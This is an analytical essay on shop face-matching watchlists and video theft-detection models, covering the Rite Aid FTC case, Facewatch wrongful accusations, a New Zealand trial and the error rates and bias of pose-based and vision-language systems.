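If a shop selects shoppers at random, its guards don't choose whom to watch. With face-matching software, whoever writes the watchlist makes that choice. An innocent shopper can still be accused if someone wrongly added her to the watchlist, if the software mistook her for someone on it, or if staff received a correct alert about someone else and approached her. Better software would prevent only the mistaken match.

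### From a report to an ejection

Facewatch, a London company, supplies face matching to more than 125 retailers with thousands of British stores, according to Biometric Update. When shop workers believe that someone has stolen something, they upload the person's image and an account of the incident. The company says in *Our Commitment to Personal Privacy* that it accepts an entry only if there are reasonable grounds to suspect the person of an unlawful act. GB News reports that moderators look at the footage and witness accounts before they add anyone to the watchlist.

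At the shop door, software converts each face into a template, a set of numbers that describes it, and compares it with the templates on the watchlist. If two templates are similar enough, a second algorithm checks the match before staff get an alert. Sainsbury's says the watchlist entries that trigger its alerts come from the store itself or from other Facewatch customers nearby.

Facewatch's standard for adding someone to its watchlist is looser than the English law on arrests after the event, which requires that an offence has actually been committed. A guard who stops a shopper gives her a chance to show a receipt, but a worker can add her to the watchlist after she has gone home.

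The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, gave the most detailed account of a retailer's watchlist when it sued the pharmacy chain Rite Aid in December 2023. Rite Aid had used face matching in hundreds of stores from at least 2012 until 2020. The FTC (2023) alleged that the company trained its security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible" to the watchlist. Staff took images from security footage, photographed people with their phones and sometimes copied identity cards. The list grew to at least tens of thousands of people, and Rite Aid generally kept their images indefinitely.

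Each alert went to an employee's phone with the enrolled image, the new image and an instruction. For most entries the instruction was "Approach and Identify", which meant asking the person to leave and calling the police if they refused. The alerts generally left out the software's confidence score, so employees couldn't tell a strong match from one that had barely passed the threshold. Rite Aid also told employees not to reveal to customers or the media that it used the technology.

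### One photograph and 900 alerts

The software can make a mistake each time it compares a shopper with a watchlist entry, so a longer list creates more opportunities for error. If *p* is the chance that it wrongly matches a shopper with one particular entry, *N* the number of entries and *M* the number of shoppers who aren't on the list, the expected number of false alerts is about *p·N·M*.

Suppose that a shop has 1,000 customers a day and that *p* is one in a million. Five people on the list come in each day, all of them from the area, and the software recognises 90% of them. These figures are invented, but they show what happens when a chain adds names from far away:

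| Watchlist | False alerts a day | Correct alerts a day | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 local people | 0.5 | 4.5 | 90% |
| 10,000 people from across the country | 10 | 4.5 | 31% |

The extra 9,500 entries can only add false matches, because none of those people visits the shop. "As many enrollments as possible" was therefore a bad target, even if every person enrolled had stolen something.

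The chance of a false match also varies between entries. A blurred or badly lit photograph lacks much of the detail that distinguishes faces, so it can resemble many people. One of Rite Aid's vendors had warned it that an enrolment without a good photo was "not useful". The company also had its own standards for lighting and pose, but staff regularly ignored them. Many of the incidents happened at night, when the cameras' images were poorest.

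One entry on Rite Aid's watchlist drew more than 900 alerts in five days, in more than 130 stores, most of those that had the technology. In multiple instances, staff asked customers to leave because of these alerts. Staff in the Bronx uploaded another image in May 2020 that drew more than 1,000 alerts by July, nearly 5% of all Rite Aid's alerts in that period. Over 99% of the alerts for that image came from across the country, in stores in or near Los Angeles. Staff recorded an outcome for fewer than 3% of them, always "Bad Match", but Rite Aid kept the entry active.

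The FTC couldn't give an overall error rate because Rite Aid had never measured one. From December 2019 to July 2020, staff failed to record an outcome for about two thirds of alerts, but they still recorded thousands of false matches. More than 5,000 alerts came from stores over 100 miles from the store that had enrolled the person. More than 2,000 came so soon after a distant store's alert for the same entry that one person could hardly have caused both. Some shoplifters travel, so a few of the 5,000 may have been correct, but the 2,000 are strong evidence of error.

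### What staff did with the alerts

Rite Aid's policy required employees to call out the enrolled person's name before asking anyone to leave, which could catch these mistakes. But by July 2020 most entries had no name, and staff recorded thousands of cases of asking someone to leave because of a nameless entry. When an alert's instructions were only to observe the customer or offer service, staff recorded asking the person to leave more often than observing.

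In one case, the software matched a Black woman with an image that employees described as "a white lady with blonde hair". The employees called the police and asked her to leave before they realised the mistake. In another, staff stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match. Police officers in the London trials also accepted many alerts that proved wrong, though they had been briefed on the system. Rite Aid's policy required one or two hours of training, mostly on how to use the app and add people to the watchlist, and the company seldom checked that staff had received it.

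The woman clearly didn't match the enrolled image, yet employees missed the difference. They are likely to miss smaller differences too, so a promise that a person reviews every alert means little without a record of how many alerts the reviewers reject.

### What the FTC found about race and sex

About 80% of Rite Aid's stores were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60% of the stores with face matching were in areas where another group was the largest. Stores in these areas were therefore about six times as likely to have the technology as the rest (0.6/0.2 divided by 0.4/0.8). Rite Aid had prioritised "urban" areas and stores on public transport routes. Even if the software had been equally accurate for everyone, this choice would have exposed Black, Latino and Asian shoppers to far more of its mistakes.

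The FTC also alleged that the software was less reliable for some groups. Alerts with low confidence scores were more often wrong, and alerts were significantly more likely to have low scores in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group than in mostly white areas. Alerts for enrolled people with typically feminine names were also significantly more likely to have low scores than alerts for those with typically masculine names.

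This evidence is indirect, because the FTC didn't count errors by the race of the shopper. Different lighting, older cameras or more entries from distant cities could also have lowered the scores in some neighbourhoods. The finding on feminine names is harder to explain this way, unless women shopped mainly in the stores with worse images. The FTC reported no such pattern for Latino areas, so the charge about Latino shoppers rests instead on where Rite Aid put the cameras. The FTC also noted that many face-matching products produce more false matches for Black, Asian and female faces. This makes the FTC's interpretation plausible, but Rite Aid had never tested whether its own system did the same.

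Rite Aid settled with the FTC under a proposed order that would ban the company from using face recognition for security for five years and make it delete the images, along with any models or algorithms derived from them. If Rite Aid later adopted another automated biometric system, it would have to test the system and notify people in writing when it added them to a list or acted against them. In a statement, Rite Aid said it "fundamentally" disagreed with the allegations, described the programme as a pilot in a limited number of stores, and said it had ended the programme before the FTC began investigating. No court ruled on the allegations. Rite Aid's denial is general, though, while many of the FTC's claims rest on counts from the company's own system.

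### Records of thefts that never happened

The BBC's *Woman mistaken for thief after shop face scan alert* reports that on 24 May 2025 a manager at a Home Bargains store in Salford told Danielle Horan, in front of other customers, to leave. She didn't know why. On 4 June she went to another branch, in Manchester, with her 81-year-old mother, and staff surrounded her at the door. After repeated emails to Facewatch and Home Bargains, she learned that someone had accused her of stealing about £10 worth of toilet rolls on 8 May. She checked her bank account and found that she had paid for them, and Facewatch agreed after reviewing the incident. It told her that it relied on information from stores and had suspended the branches involved. Home Bargains declined to comment to the BBC.

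On both visits, the software correctly recognised Horan as someone on the watchlist. A less accurate system might have missed her and left her to shop undisturbed.

Byron Long, 66, was also wrongly accused. On 29 April 2025 a member of staff at a B&M store in Cardiff told him in front of other customers that he was a thief, because a Facewatch entry accused him of stealing £75 worth of goods on 9 April. He had bought £7 of cat treats, and footage showed him paying for them. *Information Commissioner probes facial recognition case where shopper was wrongly accused* (Shipton, 2026) reports that B&M apologised and offered him a £25 voucher, which he refused. Facewatch said that users had to confirm the accuracy of entries they submitted, and that it had suspended the user responsible for this mistake.

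Both entries would have failed the non-payment step of the ASCONE rule. Someone writing a report afterwards can check that step more easily than a guard on the shop floor, because they can use the transaction record and till footage. If moderators checked these two reports, they either didn't see that evidence or didn't ask for it.

In February 2026, security staff asked Ian Clayton, 67, to leave a Home Bargains store. GB News reported that a watchlist entry had wrongly linked him to a theft, and Home Bargains declined to comment. *Shoppers Falsely Accused of Stealing by Stores Using AI Facial Recognition Tech* (Carroll, 2026) reports that the Guardian found several shoppers with similar experiences. A former security guard told the newspaper that shops had put innocent people on watchlists for "malicious reasons" (Big Brother Watch, *Innocent people are being wrongly placed on facial recognition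 watchlists*, 2026). One guard's account can't show how common this is, but a guard who dislikes a customer only has to submit a report, which the customer won't see.

Big Brother Watch, a British civil liberties group that campaigns against the technology, said in May 2026 that it had been in contact with 21 people whom shops had wrongly flagged over the past year. It had earlier told the BBC that more than 35 people had complained of being wrongly placed on watchlists. These counts include only people who discovered the accusation, disputed it and found a campaign group. A shopper whom staff quietly follow because of a false entry will probably never complain.

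### The right alert and the wrong customer

Warren Rajah, 42, was shopping at the Sainsbury's in Elephant and Castle, south London, on 27 January 2026 when staff asked him to leave and took his shopping. They pointed to a sign about face recognition. He had to send Facewatch a photograph of himself and a copy of his passport to find out that he was not on its database, according to The Independent's *Sainsbury’s shopper felt like a ‘criminal’ after facial recognition error*. Sainsbury's said the system had correctly detected a listed offender in the store, but that staff had approached the wrong man. It apologised and offered him a £75 voucher.

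On 6 August 2026, managers at Sainsbury's East Dulwich branch approached Matt Arnold, 46, at a self-checkout and refused to serve him because of an incident earlier in the week. He had already scanned his shopping and loyalty card and was waiting for someone to approve an alcohol purchase. Arnold said a member of staff told him the "AI" had identified him. Asian Trader's *Sainsbury’s pauses Facewatch system in East Dulwich store after customer wrongly challenged* reports that Sainsbury's and Facewatch both blamed human error. Facewatch said it had sent a "correct alert" that the retailer then mishandled, and it suspended the store's alerts while Sainsbury's investigated.

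Facewatch didn't say in its statement who the alert was about. If it was about someone else, Arnold's case is like Rajah's. If it was about Arnold, the match was correct but the entry or the instruction must have been wrong. The word "correct" fits both cases because Facewatch uses it only for the match.

The companies also blamed human error in the Horan and Long cases, and they were probably right. Of the four cases, Rajah's has the strongest evidence for this explanation, since Facewatch could check that he wasn't on its list. But "human error" covers mistakes that need different remedies. Someone needed to check the till before enrolling Horan and Long, and to compare Rajah's face with the picture in the alert, or ask his name, before taking his shopping. Sainsbury's says that trained staff review every alert, but checking whether two photographs match doesn't help if staff then lose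 track of which customer is in the photograph. Faster alerts might help, because the person is more likely to still be at the door. Facewatch's chief executive says alerts now take four seconds, down from an average of nine in January.

A wrongly accused shopper sometimes can't tell which mistake led to the accusation. TechRadar's *‘Shaking from head to toe’*, published in October 2026, describes a woman whom staff at a Budgens shop ordered to leave, accusing her of stealing "loads of meat" the week before. She and her husband hadn't been there for months. The software may have confused her with the thief, staff may have approached the wrong woman, or someone may have attached the wrong photograph to the report. To find out, she would need the enrolled image, the image from the door and the incident report, which are all held by the shop and the vendor.

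### What 99.98 percent could mean

Sainsbury's says that Facewatch has a "99.98 per cent accuracy rate", which, according to Biometric Update, is the result of two algorithms plus human review. Three years earlier, Facewatch (2023) gave its accuracy as 99.87%. Neither figure means much unless we know what it is a percentage of.

If the remaining 0.02% is a share of *alerts*, the system makes few mistakes. Carroll reports that Facewatch sent more than 50,000 alerts in April 2026, so about ten would have been wrong. It sent 516,739 in 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Facewatch FRT records twice as many UK retail alerts in 2025*, so about 103 would have been wrong that year.

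If it is a share of *faces scanned*, the number of mistakes depends on how many people visit the shops. Facewatch might scan about 90 million faces a month if 3,000 stores each had 1,000 visitors a day. The table shows that figure between a much lower and a much higher one:

| Faces scanned in a month | Wrong alerts at 0.02% of faces | Share of 50,000 alerts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 million | 2,000 | 4% |
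| 90 million | 18,000 | 36% |
| 250 million | 50,000 | 100% |

So with enough shoppers, a system could be 99.98% accurate in this sense even if every alert it sent was wrong. Big Brother Watch describes a London police deployment at Oxford Circus in February 2020 in which cameras scanned 8,600 faces and produced seven false alerts and one genuine one. Only 0.08% of faces triggered a false alert, so the system could be called 99.92% accurate, but seven of its eight alerts were wrong.

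The first reading is more plausible for Facewatch, because shops would probably notice if a third of their alerts flagged the wrong person. It would also take a lot of evidence to establish. If a company checked 15,000 alerts and found no errors, it could only just conclude, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 0.02% were wrong. Checking an alert properly means establishing who the person was, for example from identification. A reviewer who only compares two photographs will count a lookalike as a correct match.

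Accuracy could also mean recall, the share of people on the watchlist whom the system recognises. The College of Policing, which sets standards for police in England and Wales, explains how to measure recall in *Key performance metrics*. The police put staff or officers on a special watchlist, have them walk past the cameras and count how often the system sends an alert. The College warns against focusing too much on this number, since raising it may also raise the rate of false alerts. A supermarket could run the same test with its own employees.

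Both readings of the 0.02% exclude the errors that hurt Horan, Long and Rajah. The system matched Horan and Long correctly and sent no alert about Rajah. Suppose 1% of the people on the list are innocent and they cause 1% of the alerts. Then 500 of the 50,000 monthly alerts would point staff to innocent people, 50 times as many as the ten wrong matches.

The true share could be higher, because thieves who know they are on a list have a reason to stay away. Sainsbury's says that 90% of the people the system identified did not return (SC Media, *Sainsbury's expands facial recognition use to combat shoplifting*, 2026). If a list of 1,000 people contains 990 thieves and 10 innocent people, and 90% of the thieves stay away, 99 thieves still come in. The 10 innocent people don't know about the list, so they keep shopping until someone ejects them. Innocent people would then make up 10 of 109 returning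 visitors, or about 9%, although they are only 1% of the list. As the list deters more thieves, a larger share of its alerts fall on people who should not be on it.

### The New Zealand supermarket trial

Foodstuffs North Island, a New Zealand supermarket cooperative, ran a trial of face matching in 25 stores for about seven months in 2024. The country's Privacy Commissioner, Michael Webster, monitored the trial and published an inquiry in June 2025. The cameras made about 226 million scans, including repeated scans of the same people. The system produced 1,742 alerts, and staff confirmed 1,208 as correct matches. Staff acted on two of the nine recorded misidentifications.

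These numbers yield three very different error rates:

| What counts as an error | Divided by | Error rate | "Accuracy" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 misidentifications | 226 million scans | 0.000004% | 99.999996% |
| 9 misidentifications | 1,742 alerts | 0.5% | 99.5% |
| 534 alerts that staff did not confirm | 1,742 alerts | 31% | 69% |

The last row overstates the software's mistakes, since staff may have failed to confirm some correct matches. But it is the best guide to how far an employee should trust an alert before anyone has checked it, and it suggests that roughly three alerts in ten will fail the check. Two trained staff members had to agree on a match before anyone acted, and they seem to have caught most of the wrong alerts. Rite Aid's employees often acted without any such check.

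Foodstuffs also kept its watchlists narrow. Each store had its own list and didn't share it, so a wrong entry couldn't get someone flagged at another branch, as Horan's did. Stores enrolled people for serious harmful behaviour and left out children and vulnerable people. During the trial, Foodstuffs raised the similarity required for an alert from 90% to 92.5%. The system deleted nearly all scans within a minute.

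An evaluation for Foodstuffs compared the trial stores with similar stores that didn't have the system, and estimated that face matching reduced serious harmful behaviour by 16%. The comparison makes this much better evidence than a count of offenders who don't come back, because crime could have risen or fallen in all the stores for other reasons. But the estimate comes from a modest number of stores and relies on incidents that staff noticed and wrote down. Staff who knew about the trial might have recorded more or fewer incidents than usual.

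Webster concluded that the trial complied with New Zealand's Privacy Act, largely because of its safeguards. He didn't regard this as approval for every shop. He was also concerned that overseas companies had developed the software without training it on New Zealand's population, so he couldn't be confident that it was free of bias against Māori and Pacific people. Nine misidentifications are too few to show whether it was.

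### The retailers' case

Shops have a strong argument that a list of known offenders is a fairer basis for suspicion than a cue list. At the theft rates that the covert observers found in English department stores, a guard who picks people for loitering or carrying a large bag will be wrong about nearly all of them. Face matching ignores people who have not been reported, whatever they wear and however nervous they look. If the entries are accurate and the matches are checked, guards will pay less attention to most shoppers and more to those with a record.

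Retailers also want to protect their staff. ICO's *How data protection law can help protect businesses from crime* (2026) cites an estimate by the British Retail Consortium, a trade association, of 43,000 incidents of violence against shop workers a year. An alert at the door gives an employee time to call a colleague before a customer who hit someone last month reaches the till. This benefit doesn't depend on catching anyone. The argument is strongest for watchlists of violent people, and the New Zealand trial offers some support for it.

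The claim that 90% of identified people don't return is weaker support. Most people who steal from a shop once might stay away anyway, especially if staff have confronted them, and Sainsbury's has not published a comparison with similar offenders at stores without the system. The 90% could also include people who now steal from other shops. An innocent customer who never comes back also counts as a success. Long told the press that he hadn't returned to the B&M store since staff accused him.

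Facewatch (2023) also argued that modern algorithms had "pretty much eliminated" racial bias. That may be largely true of matching errors, though Rite Aid's vendors were selling systems with large problems only a few years earlier. But bias can also affect who is put on the watchlist. If guards watch Black shoppers more closely, they will add more of them to the list, and even software that recognised every face equally well would then send more alerts about Black shoppers.

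### The British regulator's position

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces British data protection law, has neither banned these systems nor given them general approval. It told Facewatch in February 2022 that the company had failed to balance its own and its customers' interests against people's rights. It listed breaches of several rules, including those on fairness, data retention, information about alleged crimes and the protection of children. Bonner (2023), an ICO deputy commissioner, announced in March 2023 that the ICO would take no further action because Facewatch had made improvements and promised more. One of these was to concentrate on repeat offenders and people who had committed significant offences.

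Horan's entry is hard to reconcile with that promise. She was accused of a single theft of about £10 worth of toilet rolls. Even if she had stolen them, that wouldn't make her a repeat offender, and it is doubtful that the offence was significant. Long's entry also concerned one alleged theft, though of goods worth £75.

The ICO warned Facewatch in 2023 that it might reconsider enforcement if it learned of further incidents. Shipton reports that in February 2026 the ICO confirmed to Long that it was seeking information from B&M and Facewatch about his case. In July it published *Using personal information to protect your business from crime*, guidance for small retailers that allows face matching under strict conditions. A shop must show that the system is necessary to prevent crime and that it has considered alternatives, and it must decide case by case whether to add someone to a watchlist.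 It must also complete a formal assessment of the risks, including the risk of identifying the wrong person.

For ordinary staff alerts, such as a notice behind the counter about a violent customer, the guidance tells shops to stick to known facts, limit who can see the notice and remove it when they no longer need it. In one example, a shopkeeper reviews such a notice after three months. Rite Aid's practice of keeping entries indefinitely would not have met this guidance. But the guidance leaves each shop to judge its own evidence, and it doesn't require shops to tell people they are on a list or hear their side before enrolling them. The FTC's proposed order would require Rite Aid to send written notice to anyone it enrolled in a future system.

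Alerts may soon have greater consequences. In July 2026 Facewatch announced a system that will notify the police within seconds when the most serious offenders on its list enter a participating store. Stan (2026), in *Facewatch will alert UK police in seconds when you're flagged*, reports that civil liberties groups called the plan a "dangerous escalation". An entry like Horan's shouldn't trigger such an alert, since she was accused of a petty theft. But if the decision about which offenders are the most serious relies on the stores' own reports, a false report of violence could bring officers to an innocent customer.

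## Tests of models that detect theft from video

Unlike a watchlist, which can only pick out people whom someone has already accused, a video model can flag a shopper on her first visit because it responds to her hand movements, not her identity. This makes it seem more like an act-based rule than a cue list. How close the likeness is depends on which clips the developer labeled as theft, who picked them, and what footage was labeled "normal".

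Most vendors train a model on clips that people have labelled. Researchers with footage from a working shop often use anomaly detection instead, training a model only on ordinary shopping and flagging whatever departs from it. Yagersew's system, Paza, uses a prompt that describes the acts to look for and involves no training on theft.

### Where the examples of theft come from

Shops seldom share recordings of thefts, so researchers have mostly filmed people pretending to steal. *Exploring Pose-Based Anomaly Detection for Retail Security* (Rashvand, Alinezhad Noghre and colleagues, 2025) reviews the existing collections. In one, half of the 900 videos show thefts, all acted by boys asked to hide an item in their pocket, shirt, jacket or college bag in front of a single camera. Many studies use another collection, UCF-Crime, because its crimes are real. Its 50 shoplifting videos come from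 sites such as YouTube, where people presumably post the thefts that are easy to see.

Companies also have to pay someone to label footage. Le Ludec, Cornet and Casilli (2023), in *The problem with annotation. Human labour and outsourcing between France and Madagascar*, followed this work along the outsourcing chain for products that included an algorithm to detect shoplifters. The Conversation's *How low-paid workers in Madagascar power French tech's AI ambitions* gives outlining people in camera footage as an example of the work. An annotator in Antananarivo who watches a ten-second clip can say whether a hand put a packet in a bag, but she can't see whether the shopper paid at the till five minutes later, so labelling the clip "theft" would be a guess.

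### Turning shoppers into skeletons

Rashvand and colleagues built the PoseLift dataset from 155 videos recorded by the cameras of one American shop. A real theft occurs in 43 of them. Software finds each person in the video, tracks them from frame to frame and marks 17 points on the body, such as the wrists, shoulders and hips. The researchers released only these skeletons, without faces, skin or clothes.

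Annotators then labelled each frame as shoplifting if someone was putting an item in a pocket or bag or hiding it under clothing, and as normal otherwise. The 1,500 theft frames average about 2.3 seconds per theft.

Rashvand and colleagues trained three published models on 53,353 normal frames and no thefts, so the models had no examples of what stealing looks like. Each model learned which sequences of poses were common in the shop, then scored each new frame on how normal it looked.

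The usual measure for such scores is the AUC-ROC, the chance that a randomly chosen theft frame scores as more abnormal than a randomly chosen normal one. Random guessing would score 50%. The best model, STG-NF, scored 67.5%, and the other two scored 63.4% and 60.6%. At the threshold where its two error rates are equal, STG-NF would miss 39% of the theft frames and flag 39% of the normal ones.

Rashvand and colleagues call this high detection accuracy. They also report an area under the precision-recall curve of 84% for STG-NF, but with 1,500 theft frames, 2,221 normal frames and an AUC-ROC of 67.5%, that area could not exceed about 79%. They may have treated "normal" as the class to detect, or used a different mix of frames.

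Theft is also much rarer in real footage than in the test. If 18 of 1,000 shoppers steal once each and visits last seven minutes, as in the Peterborough store, theft takes up about one second in every 10,000. A working system would do better than 39% suggests because it would combine scores over several seconds instead of sending an alert for each odd frame, but the improvement would have to be enormous.

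Rashvand and colleagues describe a false alarm that explains part of the difficulty. A shopper walked past a shelf, looked at it, took a phone out of a pocket and used it, and STG-NF scored all of this as abnormal. The model's input is a skeleton of the shopper's joints, which leaves out the phone as well as skin colour. An act-based rule depends on what happened to the goods, but a model given only joints can't distinguish a hand going to a pocket for a phone from one putting a lipstick there, except by small differences in how people move.

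Anomaly detection also changes the meaning of a flag, which now indicates only that a movement is rare, and most rare movements are innocent. Holcomb's 1973 guide for merchants had a heading for "People Who Act Differently in Any Way", which describes what an anomaly detector looks for. Someone on crutches or in a wheelchair, a person with a tremor, or a father kneeling to fasten a pushchair strap may move in ways that hardly appear in the training footage. Police cue lists also included an unusual walk.

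### Acted thefts and real ones

The same research group went on to build a much larger dataset, apparently in the same shop. For RetailS, Yao, Rashvand and colleagues (2026), in *From Offline to Periodic Adaptation for Pose-Based Shoplifting Detection*, recorded nearly 20 million normal frames over ten days of ordinary trading. Researchers acted 898 thefts in front of 15 different shelves, and the shop's security team supplied 53 real ones from two years of recordings. Having both kinds of theft under the same cameras let them compare how well models did on each. The figures below are AUC-ROC scores:

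| Model | Trained on | Acted thefts | Real thefts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| STG-NF | PoseLift | 88.1% | 61.4% |
| STG-NF | RetailS | 87.2% | 63.2% |
| SPARTA | PoseLift | 77.8% | 56.8% |
| SPARTA | RetailS | 74.9% | 58.2% |
| TSGAD | PoseLift | 59.4% | 59.1% |
| TSGAD | RetailS | 52.0% | 62.2% |

STG-NF, the best model, lost about 25 points when it moved from acted thefts to real ones. Giving it some 370 times as much normal footage to learn from won back less than two. Yao and colleagues attribute the gap to changes over time in the cameras, the layout and shoppers' behaviour. It may also be that actors hide things more plainly than thieves do, since an actor has no reason to wait until nobody can see. (Blankenburg's assistant needed only a few days of stealing coffee to lose most of his nervous habits.)

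The real-theft scores are uncertain. STG-NF, trained on PoseLift, scored 67.5% on the original 43 incidents but 61.4% when the test set grew to 53. A difference of one or two points between models is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

The 53 real thefts are also only those that the shop's staff noticed and kept. If the shop had only 100 customers a day and 1.5% of them stole, there would have been about 1,100 thefts in those two years, and the dataset would hold about one in twenty. The real incidents cluster in front of three of the six cameras, and the most common method is hiding goods in trousers. Thieves may prefer those aisles and that method, or staff may watch those aisles and find that method easiest to spot. The footage can't show which explanation is right, because these are selective labels. Even a model that detected all 53 might miss the kinds of theft that staff overlook.

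The "normal" footage will include some thieves whom nobody spotted. A few seconds of theft among 20 million frames will hardly change what the model learns. Unnoticed thefts matter more in testing, because a correct alert about one counts as a false alarm.

Yao and colleagues also tested a system that retrains on new footage every half-day or day. The model scores footage as it arrives and stores the frames it rates as normal, and each round of retraining uses one frame of acted theft for every nine of these. In 91.6% of their comparisons, this worked better than training the model once. But the model's own ratings determine which frames count as normal in retraining. If it rates a wheelchair user's movements as abnormal, those frames stay out of the next round, and it gets no better at recognising her as an ordinary customer. If it fails to detect a method of stealing, it retrains on that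 footage as normal shopping.

The researchers knew that such a loop could amplify bias, so they kept the alert threshold and the nine-to-one mix fixed and updated on a set schedule. These measures should stop the system from drifting quickly, but they don't help shoppers whose frames are never included in the updates. Adding a random sample of all frames, whatever their score, would help these shoppers but would also include a few more thefts.

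### A prompt in place of training

In Paza, a vision-language model makes the final decision, using images that show the goods as well as the body. Software that needs less computing power decides when to consult it, using the trigger rule described earlier. The person must be in view for at least three seconds and must also be near an object, have a hand near the torso or have picked up an item. The rule is looser than it sounds, because "hand near torso" means that a wrist is within 30% of the person's height from the middle of the body. For a man 1.8 metres tall that is 54 centimetres, which probably includes a wrist hanging at his side. Yagersew estimates that 5% to 15% of the people tracked will set off the trigger, which seems low for a rule this loose.

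When the rule is met, the system takes five evenly spaced frames from the last five seconds and crops them to the person with a small margin. The crop leaves out most of the surroundings, such as a basket on the floor or a friend holding the rest of the shopping.

The prompt has the model compare the frames in order, because an item visible early on and missing later may have been hidden. The item may also be back on the shelf or behind the shopper's arm. The prompt lists specific acts: putting items in pockets or bags, tucking them under clothing, hiding them behind the body, palming small items, and moving items from shelves towards the body. Yagersew argues that listing acts instead of asking "is this person stealing?" reduces ambiguity and ties the answer to what is visible.

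That is an advantage because a guard can check "put a small object in the right jacket pocket" against the clip, but can only agree or disagree with "seems to be stealing". The list is still a poor definition of theft. Its last item describes every customer who picks something up, and shoppers with reusable bags also put things in bags. No item concerns paying or leaving, so even a correct answer covers only the selection and concealment steps of the guards' six-step rule.

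Asking about acts may also produce more accusations than asking for a judgement, as it usually did when Balagopalan and colleagues had people label pictures. Yagersew didn't compare the two wordings, so nobody knows whether a VLM would respond the same way.

The model's "uncertain" verdict, one of three, covers a stated confidence in theft of 30% to 70%. This verdict also sends an alert, so staff can get one about someone whom the model rates as probably innocent.

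The test on 169 acted clips used the model Qwen3.6-Plus and cost $0.99 in total. Yagersew reports a recall of 59.3%, a precision of 89.5% and a specificity of 92.8%, which means a false positive rate of 7.2%. The clips seem to come from a collection that Rashvand and colleagues describe as filmed from one angle and not in a real shop. Its normal clips show people walking about and inspecting goods. If none of them show someone reaching for a phone or packing a canvas bag, the false positive rate was measured only on behavior that is easy to tell from theft.

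Yagersew blames the missed thefts on the use of only five frames, since an item can disappear between two of them, and expects much higher recall in live use because the trigger will fire at the moment of the suspicious movement. The trigger rule as written makes this doubtful. It can fire once a shopper has stood near the goods for three seconds, before she has touched anything, and it can't fire on her again for ten seconds. If she keeps meeting the conditions, the VLM receives about five seconds of video in every ten. It would miss about a quarter of concealments lasting 2.3 seconds, as in PoseLift, receive another quarter in full, and receive only part of the rest. Live recall could be higher or lower than 59.3%, and Yagersew hasn't yet tested the trigger and the VLM together.

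### One visit, many clips

If the system checks each shopper once, its precision falls from 89.5% on the test clips to about 13% at the Peterborough theft rate of 1.8%. Among 1,000 shoppers, it would flag 11 of the 18 thieves and 71 of the 982 honest people. If 8% of shoppers steal, which is close to the two American estimates, precision is about 42%.

These figures assume the error rates measured on the clips are accurate. With only six false alarms in 83 normal clips, the true false-alarm rate for such clips could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 15%. At the Peterborough theft rate, that range alone puts precision between about 7% and 25%.

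They also assume that a VLM does as well in a shop as on acted clips. Signal detection theory allows a rough comparison, because d′ = √2 · z(AUC) for two bell curves of equal width. STG-NF's sensitivity (d′) was about 1.7 on acted thefts, the same as that of Paza's VLM on its clips, but about 0.5 on real thefts. If the VLM's sensitivity fell as far and it still caught 59.3% of thefts, it would flag about 40% of honest shoppers, and fewer than 3% of its flags would be correct at the Peterborough rate. The VLM may well do better, since it wasn't trained on a particular shop and can see the goods. But the only direct comparison of acted and real thefts gives no reason to assume that results on acted clips reliably predict results on real thefts.

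The assumption of one check per visit is the least realistic. A shopper who stays ten minutes can go to the VLM dozens of times. The next table supposes that a thief's visit includes one clip of the theft, that all her other clips are innocent, and that the errors are independent:

| Checks per visit | Honest shoppers flagged at least once | Thieves flagged at least once | Precision if 1.8% steal | Precision if 8% steal |
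| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 7% | 59% | 13% | 42% |
| 5 | 31% | 70% | 4% | 16% |
| 10 | 53% | 79% | 3% | 12% |

The VLM catches some of the extra thieves by luck, because it misreads an innocent moment. In practice the errors won't be independent. A woman who keeps her phone in her coat may set off an alert each time she checks her shopping list. The system would therefore flag fewer different people than the table suggests and bother some of them repeatedly.

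Yagersew expects far fewer checks, between 10 and 60 an hour for 20 to 100 shoppers. If the trigger were that selective and never missed a thief, about one alert in five would be correct at the Peterborough rate, which is better than checking everyone once. Staff in a shop open 12 hours a day would still get between 9 and 52 false alarms a day. They could review and dismiss each clip in seconds, so a shop might accept the false alarms. But a guard who has dismissed 40 clips since the morning may not look hard at the next one, or may stop dismissing them.

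Yagersew also proposes logging every verdict as a weak label and later training a cheaper model on these labels to handle common cases. Unless someone checked the labels first, they would include the VLM's mistakes, such as the hallucinated thefts that the paper warns about.

### Errors by group

None of the three studies reports errors by race, sex, age or disability. Rashvand and colleagues say that pose data addresses concerns about bias, but they didn't test this. Yao and colleagues report results by model, training set and update schedule, but not by type of shopper. Yagersew says the trigger could flag some groups disproportionately, because software locates wrists and hips less reliably on some body types and under some clothes. He advises shops to run their own audits.

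Skeletons leave out skin colour, which removes the most direct route for racial bias, but they keep height, proportions and gait, so a model can still react to age, sex or disability. A long loose coat or robe can also make the skeleton inaccurate. Staff bias would enter earlier, through the choice of which thefts to record.

Paza's VLM has no such protection. The paper says that faces are unrecognisable in its monitoring interface, but the VLM receives cropped pictures of the person, in which skin and clothes may be visible. Yagersew relies on the prompt to keep the VLM to hands and posture.

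Testing whether a system wrongly flags one group more often than another doesn't take much data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 14% and 7%, a researcher needs about 290 clips of honest shoppers from each group. Paza's test had 83 such clips in total.

### What the vendors disclose

Veesion, which dominates this market, says more about what its software doesn't do than about its error rate. In a submission to a French public consultation, Veesion (2023) said that the software analyses only gestures and attitudes, and doesn't recognise faces or follow individual customers. Its co-founder Benoît Koenig told Sud Ouest (2024) that the gestures are putting an item in a bag or in clothing, taking it out of its packaging, and grabbing many items in quick succession. The last gesture fits both a thief clearing a shelf and a customer buying many tins of the same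 food.

The newspaper describes an alert sent to the manager's phone at a supermarket in the Bordeaux area. It read "suspicious gesture close to the body" and included a ten-second clip of a customer slipping a cheese into her coat. The guard received it too, and could wait to see whether she took the cheese out at the till. Used this way, the system watches customers, but the act-based rule still determines whether the guard stops them. It helps that the alert describes a gesture without accusing anyone, although the word "suspicious" already interprets that gesture.

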